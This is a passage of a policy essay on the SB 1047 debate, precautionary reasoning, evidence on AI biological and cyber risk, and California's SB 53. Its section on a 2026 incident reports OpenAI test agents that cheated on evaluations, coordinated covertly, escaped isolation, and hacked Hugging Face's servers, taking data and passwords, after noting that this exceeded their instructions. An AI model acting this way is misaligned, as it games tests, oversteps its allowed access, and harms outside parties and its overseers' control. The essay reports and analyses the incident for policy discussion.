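The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that Bengio chaired, calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". When AI advances quickly, policymakers may have to act without much scientific evidence. Early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities suddenly leap ahead.

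The same report describes two ways of easing the dilemma. Some risk frameworks require particular safeguards once new evidence of danger appears. These leave the burden of proof with those who fear the model, and they work if the evidence appears early enough. Other frameworks require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, which moves the burden to the developer, much as the February draft of SB 1047 did. The enrolled bill fell between the two.

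*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by a group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047, took up the dilemma in June 2025, less than nine months after the veto. It quotes the international definition at length and treats disagreement among experts as a sign of fundamental uncertainty about where AI is heading. The report accepts that waiting has risks too, but this wasn't an endorsement of SB 1047, since the dilemma applies equally to the risks of legislating too early.

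The wording in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is slightly more favorable to the critics than before. The 2025 version warned that an early measure might not work, and the new one adds that ineffective measures can become entrenched. It also warns that waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. The environmental impact statements that Thierer complains about illustrate how a modest requirement can become entrenched.

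### Precaution against precaution

Thierer suggests replacing the precautionary principle with an "anti-catastrophe principle" in the worst cases, drawing on Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objects that strong precaution contradicts itself because almost every choice, including regulating or doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm. A principle that forbids risky steps until someone proves them safe therefore forbids the precaution as well.

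Suppose a new AI model could speed up the search for medicines but could also help someone make a pathogen. Either releasing or withholding it might lead to deaths, so a strong version of the precautionary principle rules out both. Sunstein thinks people who find the principle helpful are usually considering only one of the dangers, often the newer or more vivid one.

Sunstein's objection is much stronger against the Wingspread statement than against the Rio Declaration, because weak precaution holds only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, which he accepts. His objection doesn't vindicate permissionless innovation either, because regulators who wait for harm by default can overlook the dangers of a product as easily as those who follow strong precaution can overlook the dangers of banning it.

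Sunstein's principle is narrower. When people can't assign a probability to a possible catastrophe, he thinks it can be reasonable to guard against the worst case. He adds limits, some of which Thierer quotes in his notes. Regulators must consider what a precaution costs, choose the least expensive way to achieve their goal, and avoid steps that "would create catastrophic risks of their own". The enrolled SB 1047 fits these limits fairly well because it let a careful developer proceed. The February draft fits them less well because it could have stopped a beneficial model over a doubt nobody could resolve.

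Thierer's exception is stricter than the idea he borrowed. Sunstein wrote his principle for catastrophes of unknown probability, but Thierer's table limits the exception to highly probable harms. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, a 2007 article that Thierer also cites, Sunstein warned that politicians tend to postpone precautions when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. His main example was climate change. Requiring the harm to be immediate would build that tendency into the rule and exclude the cases that worried Sunstein.

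### When a loss ends the game

The risk writer and former options trader Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three colleagues defended a much stronger principle in a 2014 paper on genetically modified organisms. They accept weighing costs against benefits for harms that stay local, and reserve precaution for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through an entire system, with human extinction as the extreme case. For such harms, they would require whoever proposes the activity to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

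Their reason is that averages are misleading when a loss can be irrecoverable. A gambler who loses a small stake can keep playing and may come out ahead over many rounds, but one who loses everything can't play again, however favorable the odds were. If an activity carries a probability *p* of ruin each year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 90 percent, and of surviving a thousand years about 37 percent. The benefits gained in the meantime don't make up for this, because ruin destroys them too.

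Most of the harms listed in SB 1047 are not ruin in this sense. A chemical attack or a sabotaged power grid could kill thousands of people, but the rest of the world would survive and could learn from it, as Wildavsky hoped. A pathogen that spreads from person to person or an AI system that nobody could shut down might qualify. A law based on the ruin argument would therefore have covered fewer harms than SB 1047 and regulated them more strictly. Supporters who rely on the argument would have trouble explaining why the bill required only reasonable care.

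The yearly risk is also constant in the formula, but people can reduce it, sometimes with new technology. Better vaccines, for example, would make future pathogens less dangerous. Thierer likewise argues that blocking innovation can itself create existential risks.

A deeper difficulty is deciding which stories of ruin to take seriously. Taleb and his colleagues thought that genetically modified crops posed such a risk, but farmers have grown them widely since the 1990s without any sign of ruin. Taleb and his colleagues could correctly reply that decades without disaster don't prove safety, but one could say the same about any fear. The ruin argument explains why a small probability may matter, but applying it requires separate evidence that the probability isn't negligible.

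### Did supporters defend precaution by name?

Prominent supporters of SB 1047 usually answered critics by calling the bill light-touch, though they could have openly defended it as weak precaution. Zvi Mowshowitz said that under the final text nobody would ever have to "prove" anything or fully prevent all harms. That is a good answer to the charge of strong precaution, but it doesn't distinguish the bill from weak precaution, because the bill asked developers to act against serious harms before anyone was certain of them.

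Bengio, one of the bill's best-known supporters, did appeal to the principle by name after the veto. In a February 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Citing the precautionary principle, they wrote that there was a strong need for safer alternatives to the industry's pursuit of autonomous agents. They were arguing about what researchers should build, not defending SB 1047.

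### What would a duty have to achieve?

Thierer asks for benefit-cost analysis, and a simple version shows how much the result depends on the size of the harm. In this illustrative calculation, the $500 million threshold comes from the bill and the other figures are assumptions.

Learned Hand's test for one person's precaution can also be applied to a legal duty. The duty is justified if Δ*p* × *L* > *C*, where Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of a disaster, *L* is the loss and *C* is the duty's cost, so the probability must fall by more than *C*/*L*. Two hypothetical costs are $2 million for testing, paperwork and audits for one model, and $1 billion if a rule delays the model. Two possible losses are $500 million and $130 billion. The larger loss is roughly equivalent to 10,000 deaths at $13 million each, which is close to the value that federal agencies use for a statistical life.

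| Loss if the disaster happens | Fall in probability needed to justify $2 million | Fall in probability needed to justify $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.4 percentage points | 200 points, which is impossible |
| $130 billion | About 0.0015 points | About 0.77 points |

A duty can't remove more than the whole risk, so somebody who thinks a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $500 million loss should reject even the $2 million duty if that is the only harm it prevents. But somebody who puts the chance of a $130 billion disaster at only 1 in 10,000 should accept the duty if it removes about 15 percent of that risk. The delay is much harder to justify. If it removed a quarter of the risk, it would be justified only if the model's chance of causing the $130 billion disaster were above 3 percent to begin with.

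Inexpensive duties meant to prevent mass death are therefore easy to defend, even for a skeptic, but long delays are not. This may explain part of the disagreement over SB 1047. The two sides were using different columns of the table, since supporters pictured modest costs for tests and audits, while Ball, in February, pictured a regulatory process lasting months or years.

The method has serious limits. Nobody knows Δ*p*, the fall in probability, so the calculation shows what a person would have to believe to support a duty, but not whether that belief is true. Δ*p* must also account for substitution. If half of the attackers a safeguard stopped would switch to a foreign open-weight model and succeed, the safeguard would have to stop twice as many to be worth the same money.

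A single figure for the loss is also misleading, because disasters vary enormously in size. Suppose that one disaster in a hundred killed 10 million people instead of 10,000. At the same value per life, that disaster would cost $130 trillion and add $1.3 trillion to the average loss, ten times the original figure. The result would then depend mostly on the rarest case, which is also the one people know least about. If the worst case is extinction and the loss is treated as unlimited, almost any precaution appears to be worth almost any price, and the calculation can no longer be used to distinguish sensible precautions from absurd ones.

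A delay would cost far more than $1 billion if it postponed an important medicine or gave a hostile government the lead, and it might even make a disaster more likely. The $13 million figure is also weak, because economists derive it largely from the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, and the victims of an engineered pathogen would not have agreed to their risk in exchange for pay.

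The formula also treats each duty as a one-time decision. Test results from one model would help developers and legislators estimate the danger of the next, so a testing duty could be worth more than the harm it directly prevents. A delay would provide much less information unless somebody used the time to run tests.

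## Were the harms named in the bill theoretical?

On 27 August 2024, critics of SB 1047 wrote to Governor Newsom urging him to veto it. In the letter, which the R Street Institute published, they called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical". They wrote that nobody had misused a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties, and that the latest independent research had concluded that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so posed no existential threat to humanity.

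The first reason was accurate in 2024 and apparently still is in October 2026. But it shows only that a disaster hasn't happened, and it concerns only mass casualties. The bill also listed cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage and criminal conduct by models acting on their own. The signatories relied on the study to argue that models could not cause such harms.

### The study behind the letter

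The signatories quoted a University of Bath press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), not the paper. Their footnote leads to ScienceDaily, which republishes such releases, and the sentence they quoted is almost word for word the release's opening.

The researchers, from Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, wanted to explain why language models can do tasks nobody trained them to do. Models can answer questions about social situations, for example, and earlier researchers had taken this as a sign that they had learned about such situations. If abilities like that simply appear as models grow, dangerous ones might appear without warning. After thousands of experiments, the team attributed these abilities to a combination of memory, fluency and in-context learning, which means working out how to do a task from a few examples in the prompt. They found no complex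 reasoning emerging by itself.

That finding is about where a model's abilities come from, and SB 1047 didn't depend on it. A model could help a user grow a pathogen by combining memorized facts with examples the user supplies, and the harm would be the same as if the model had learned the skill independently. The harms named in the bill were also far smaller than human extinction, so a study could rule out an existential threat without ruling out a $500 million cyberattack.

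The researchers went beyond their experiments when they predicted that larger models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. They had tested existing models, while the bill applied only to bigger ones that nobody had built yet. One author, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, said it was not valid to fear that a model would do something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". In July 2026, OpenAI's models did something to another company that fits that description quite well.

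The signatories also left out the qualifications. According to the press release, people could still misuse the technology, and Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Tayyar Madabushi's views did support the signatories' position on policy, since he thought it premature to regulate based on perceived existential threats.

### What supporters had in 2024

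Supporters didn't have much evidence either, and offered mostly forecasts. Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms* quoted a letter from tech workers who believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The views of people who build the models deserve attention, but "may soon" implies that the risks had not yet arrived. A state senator told KQED (2024) that the harms in the bill were ones "people are trying to perpetrate today". People do try to attack power grids, for example, but the senator's statement leaves open whether AI helps them.

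Scott Wiener did not claim that the harms had begun. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* reported that he complained of a history of waiting for technology to do harm "and then wringing our hands". Newsom gave the signatories their veto, but he agreed with Wiener on this point, writing in his veto message that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before it acted.

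### Biological weapons

The best later evidence for the critics concerns biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

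The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goals but gave them no protocols or list of materials. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
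| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. By the end, the people using AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, and those without it had grown more confident that it would have helped them.

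Other results suggest that AI helped. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised afterward and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

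So few people finished that the trial could not have detected even a large effect on the main outcome. If ten people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, against the five in the other group, the same statistical test would have given a P-value of about 0.14, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the small number who succeed. Five beginners completed the core tasks with only the internet, which supports the critics' point about marginal risk but is hardly reassuring.

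Hong and colleagues studied only beginners working alone, but a state program or a well-funded group would start with trained staff. A tool may help trained staff a great deal even if it does little for beginners. There is little other public evidence, because earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or limited to about ten people.

In biology, it is still defensible to call the mass deaths theoretical, but the term fits AI assistance less well because researchers have measured some help for novices, although it is modest and uncertain.

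### Cyberattacks

In February 2024, Dean Ball's example of an uncontrollable misuse was a phishing email, which hardly needs AI. By the spring of 2026 he was writing about Mythos, a model that could do the difficult part of an attack. Anthropic had announced it but considered it too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. According to Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Mythos finds security flaws in software and often combines several into one working attack. Previously only elite specialists could do this, so the model greatly reduced the cost of such attacks.

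Some people suspected Anthropic of hyping Mythos to advertise it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft had joined Anthropic's effort to repair the flaws that Mythos found, and all seemed to think the danger was real. So did the federal government, whose Federal Reserve chair and Treasury secretary called an urgent meeting of bank leaders about the model. Ball thought that the charge of hype was already out of date, and that even if it were not, other American companies would soon build something equal or better. In September, OpenAI announced in "Path to Astra" that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework.

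These are judgments about capability, and the same capability can be used to attack software or to repair it. Ball noted that Mythos found flaws that already existed, some of which hostile governments may have been exploiting for years. The companies that maintain software have strong reasons to fix the flaws a model finds. If they get access first, they can use the ability that could bring down a bank's computers to make those computers more secure. A lot therefore depends on who gets the model and when, a question about release that SB 1047 would have required developers to consider.

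No public report appears to blame an AI model for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. But critics claimed in 2024 that the harm was entirely theoretical. People with money at stake no longer think so when a model's maker withholds it from sale and the Treasury calls in the banks.

### A model acting on its own

SB 1047 also covered cases where a model acting with little human supervision caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. A smaller version of this happened in July 2026, though in 2024 it had sounded more like science fiction than the bill's other harms.

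OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what its models did during internal tests of their hacking ability. The company ran the models with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers, to find out what they could do. The agents, meaning copies of the models working on separate tasks, were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. But they left messages for each other in a shared piece of software, used flaws unknown to the software's makers to reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There they ran commands on dozens of servers and took passwords and some private data. Between 13 and 19 July they also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

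Nobody told the agents to do any of this; they were trying to cheat on the test. Before July, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents stuck on those tasks accounted for almost all of the discussion on the message board. They went looking for answers elsewhere. Some noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their instructions, and then carried on. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores, because they had misunderstood how the company was grading them.

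Much of this rests on OpenAI's own investigation, and the outside check was short. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at the company for METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and described their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they could not independently examine the weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs in those weeks that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI has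 little reason to exaggerate its own failure, so the main facts are probably correct.

Breaking into a company's servers and copying its private data would be a crime if a person did it, and no person directed this incident. It therefore matches the conduct described in the bill, but it falls far short of the damage described there, because nobody is known to have been hurt and nothing OpenAI reported suggests a loss near $500 million. The other incidents of 2026 do not appear to have come close either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two, a May incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

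The July attack does not look like an isolated event. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behavior, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in July. Most cheating by models is simpler, such as finding an answer on a public website, but OpenAI reports that cheating becomes more complex as models become more capable.

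### Would the bill have covered a test?

The attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing, and the one mainly responsible was never meant for sale. A law whose duties began only at release would not have covered them. Some of SB 1047's duties began before training, but it isn't obvious that OpenAI would have violated them.

The main model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, so it would very probably have been a covered model. Before training it, OpenAI would have needed a safety and security protocol, reasonable protections, and the ability to shut the model down. A shutdown switch would have been of limited use in July, because OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. To fault the protections, the state would have had to show that reasonable care against a *critical* harm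 required better isolation or monitoring. A developer could answer that it had guarded against disasters and that this break-in was not one.

The bill's ban on using a model at unreasonable risk would have been even harder to apply, because the enrolled text exempted reasonable evaluation and lawyers would have argued over what "reasonable" meant. OpenAI had a good reason to reduce the safeguards, since testing a model that has been told to refuse can't measure what it is able to do. SB 1047 itself required developers to test for dangerous abilities, so a critic could fairly object that such a law creates more occasions for accidents like this one. But OpenAI was already running the tests without any such law, and a protocol ought to address things like testing hacking ability on a network with a way out to the internet.

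If the Attorney General had proved a violation, the stolen data might have been enough for a fine, which did not require a critical harm.

The bill would most plausibly have made a difference to reporting. It set a 72-hour deadline for reporting autonomous behavior and critical failures of control, if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a day after it traced the attack to its own agents, so it would have met a deadline that ran from that discovery. But in late May, one of its internal teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. If that team's knowledge counted as the company's, and if the May events were serious enough, OpenAI would have had to tell the state about them more than a month before the attack. Both conditions are debatable. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident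 Is Not Mandatory* that the episode showed a need for better rules on sharing such information.

The attack also exposes a gap in the critics' alternative of punishing people who misuse AI. Nobody misused AI in the July 2026 attack, so a criminal law aimed at malicious users would not have applied, though Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence.

### How the critics have read these events

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson have mostly kept to their position. Both spoke to Politico for *Why AI vetting is freaking people out* in the spring, after Mythos and two months before the Hugging Face attack, when the White House was considering government approval for new models. Thierer called dealing with harms after they occur the "heart and soul" of American technology governance. He also worried that approval might conflict with the First Amendment, which forbids officials to censor speech in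 advance. Chilson expected approval to create a false sense of security because lab tests can reveal only so much about a general-purpose technology. But he supported voluntary testing by the Commerce Department, since the government may know things about foreign adversaries that companies don't.

The July attack involved a different problem from the one Chilson discussed, and it doesn't refute his argument. He feared that tests would miss what happens after release. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Politico in the same article that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally. She said that rules on release would do nothing about these risks, and that delay would keep powerful models away from outside experts for longer. After the attack, Toner (2026) called it a turning point, the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed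 and carried out. Her point about internal use supports Thierer and Chilson's case against pre-release licensing, but it also counts against waiting until the public is harmed.

Ball's position changed more. In August 2024 he accepted that something like SB 1047 might be justified if AI were already dangerous enough, but denied that it was. In May 2026 he wrote that senior Trump administration officials had systematically underrated catastrophic risk. He argued that markets and tort liability often handle such risks badly and that deliberate regulation is often necessary. This is consistent with his old rule that policy should respond to known facts, since the facts had changed. He still feared overreaction, partly because governments use software flaws for espionage and so have their own reasons to keep software insecure. He complained that federal officials had stumbled into "basically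 a licensing regime" with no legal basis, which he considered worse than anything planned under Biden.

Some on the free-market side share that complaint. The Cato Institute, which played little part in the SB 1047 debate, objected in 2026 that federal evaluation of frontier models seemed arbitrary, with no public standard for what makes a model safe, though it also considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed. *The Daily Dish*, published by the center-right think tank American Action Forum, treated the July attack as a sign that congressional action was overdue. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) discussed it alongside the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and argued that AI policy keeps regulating the wrong thing. Kate Klonick wrote in Lawfare that the real lesson was about hype that misdirects regulators,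 not about rogue AI.

The most optimistic reading came from the political writer Richard Hanania. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) compared the test to crashing cars without seatbelts or airbags and finding that the dummies die. He is right that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and we can infer little from the attack about how often a customer's model would do the same. But the comparison fails because crash tests happen on a closed track, and this attack reached an outside party.

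In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, described an attack that no human was involved in or intended. He wrote that it did real harm and showed that society doesn't yet know how to build powerful agents safely. Some security experts had told the magazine that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would move policymakers. Aaron Wildavsky defended risk-taking after the Three Mile Island accident, and his followers could do the same here. The damage was limited, OpenAI published what went wrong, and it has since tightened its isolation and monitoring, which is how trial and error is supposed to work. But Wildavsky's argument depends on people being able to see the errors. Here the first signs appeared in May, the people handling the security response in early July did not understand them, and Hugging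 Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI knew they were its own.

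## Did the critics accept a law that asked only for disclosure?

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to show that a model is safe. Critics of a reversed burden of proof therefore had little left to object to, though those who opposed any state rule for frontier models had as much reason to complain as before.

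### What SB 53 requires

The law has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the approach "very light-touch" in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, explaining that the bill prescribes no standards and only makes developers explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

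The new law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. SB 1047 did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass", and its damage threshold was $500 million. The new definition covers only three kinds of event: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, and a model's escape from human control. The phishing attack Dean Ball described in 2024 would fall outside the definition because a human hacker directed it.

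Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, their safeguards, their security for unreleased weights and their use of outside evaluators. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

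Frontier developers of any size must publish basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk, no shutdown requirement and no audits. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, added that the bill created no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement in early September. It also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and dropped the whistleblower protection for contractors. SB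 53 is stricter in one way, since the state can fine a developer for a missing report even if nobody was hurt, while SB 1047's percentage fine required harm or an imminent threat.

Under SB 53, a developer may release a model even if experts can't agree whether it is dangerous, provided that the developer publishes its assessment and follows its own framework. But if a company promises in its framework not to release a model until tests have ruled out serious help with biological weapons, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable, and the company has taken on the burden of proof that the think tanks said SB 1047 imposed. Another company can promise much less, and a company that regrets its promise can rewrite it as long as it explains why.

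The duty to report incidents is narrow. The law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack may not have had to be reported. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over each of these conditions. SB 1047's reporting duty did not depend on deception.

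### Precaution drops out of the argument

The Center for Data Innovation is the clearest comparison because it was represented on the June 2024 letter that criticized SB 1047 as precautionary. Omaar gave the center's view of SB 53 in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* and did not repeat the charge. Omaar praised the incident reports and whistleblower protections, and thought that the same provisions in a federal law could have been "imperfect but genuine progress". Omaar also preferred the new law's flexibility to SB 1047's annual audits against "rigid safety mandates". SB 1047 did require audits, but the enrolled bill let developers write the protocols that the auditors would check.

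Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* was even more favorable. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, publishes the magazine that had run several attacks on SB 1047. It called the new law a better first step and praised it for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". That description is strange, because no AI model had caused a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 defines. The harms were about as hypothetical as in 2024, but the state now demanded less because of them. The foundation's other reason was better. It thought the reports would give policymakers the information they needed to write later rules.

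Ball was at Mercatus when SB 1047 passed and later advised the Trump White House on AI. By September 2025 he had moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. His remarks on SB 53 are therefore not evidence of what Mercatus thought.

He told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would not do much to make the average American trust AI companies, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) quotes him as calling SB 53 and its New York counterpart "technically sophisticated" and mostly clear about what developers are able to do. In 2024 he had complained that SB 1047 required something developers could not do.

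Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the working group that Newsom convened after the veto. In the signing announcement from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), she and her two co-leaders welcomed SB 53 as a move toward the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Will Rinehart of the center-right American Enterprise Institute said SB 53 might become a "minimum viable product" for a consensus law, according to Stocktonia.

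R Street and the Abundance Institute, which criticized SB 1047 as precautionary in 2024, do not appear to have issued a statement on SB 53 itself. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, an excerpt from an outside article, argues that state AI laws in general reject Thierer's permissionless innovation in favor of "broad compliance duties". Cato and Mercatus had no institutional position on SB 1047 to maintain or change.

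### A state law, however mild

Omaar objected mainly that California had passed the law instead of Congress. Omaar expected other states to copy the idea but not the details, so that companies would have to comply with conflicting rules, and wrote that state action on AI safety creates fragmentation that harms innovation "by definition". If that is true, no amendment could have made SB 53 acceptable, because the objection applies to any state law on AI safety, whatever it requires.

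New York soon provided a partial test. Its legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) found that some differences from California's law remained, as Omaar had predicted, but that the amendments had brought the act closer to it.

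Omaar also predicted that SB 53 would make a federal deal harder, because Republicans would treat it as the leftmost position and negotiate away from it. Ball, who had worked for a Republican White House, instead used it as a starting point for a federal bill.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz shared Omaar's view. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said that the "biggest danger" of SB 53 was the precedent it set for states to govern the national AI market, Industry Insider — California reported. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 partly meets that request: the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule in place of its own incident reports if the federal rule is at least as strict.

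### Paperwork

The remaining objections concerned cost. Engine, a startup advocacy group, said in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) that SB 53 would add cost and uncertainty, but less than SB 1047 would have. Engine mistakenly thought developers would have to share their safety plans every three months. Only large developers file quarterly summaries, which cover only the risks of internal use. The Reason Foundation feared that companies would keep filing these summaries when nothing had changed, and that useful information would be lost among routine reports.

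The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the groups complained that a company could pay $1 million for a paperwork error, and they asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. For the smallest company in the upper tier, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

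The same associations complained that the bill covered too few companies. They pointed out that small firms can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done, and that Newsom's own working group had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. That is a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but extending the duties to smaller firms would be more precautionary and would increase the law's total cost.

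| Critic of SB 1047 | View of SB 53 | Precaution | State authority | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Worth doing, but better as a federal law | Not raised against SB 53 | Main objection | Modest for large firms |
| Center for Data Innovation | Good substance, wrong level of government | Not raised | Decisive | Duplicate compliance |
| Reason Foundation | Better first step | Praised the law for avoiding it | Feared a patchwork | Feared box-ticking |
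| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Not raised in McCune's remarks | "Biggest danger" | Burden on startups |
| Chamber of Commerce and allies | Opposed unless amended | Not the main complaint | Not the main complaint | Fines, deadlines, trade secrets |

### A pause for learning

The think tanks proposed their alternative before SB 53's text was final. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) urged a House working group on 3 April 2025 to override state AI rules that interfere with interstate commerce. He doubted that Congress could soon agree on a national framework, so he suggested that it could instead forbid certain new AI rules at every level of government for a limited time, while existing laws continued to apply. He argued that the pause would give small firms and open-source developers breathing space and policymakers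 time to learn which problems deserved regulation.

He wrote that the moratorium should, "at a minimum", stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, and gave SB 1047 as his example. But that description also fits a law that requires only disclosure from the developers of such models, so the moratorium would have applied equally to SB 53 and the February 2024 draft of SB 1047.

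Thierer cited two precedents. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which had little to do with safety, temporarily barred states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce. Congress made the ban permanent in 2016, which shows that a temporary pause can last. The second, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, limits federal rules on the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft until 2028. Those passengers accept the risk in writing. The Federal Aviation Administration still licenses launches to protect people on the ground, and most victims of the harms in SB 1047 would be like those people, who have not agreed to the risk.

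A moratorium also goes further than the default in Thierer's book, which allows restrictions when someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. State legislatures could not act on such a case during a moratorium. People might also learn less if the moratorium stopped states from requiring the incident reports that would show which dangers were real.

Congress came close to adopting the idea. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senators negotiated a five-year version, which the privacy organization EPIC called "a gift to Big Tech". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

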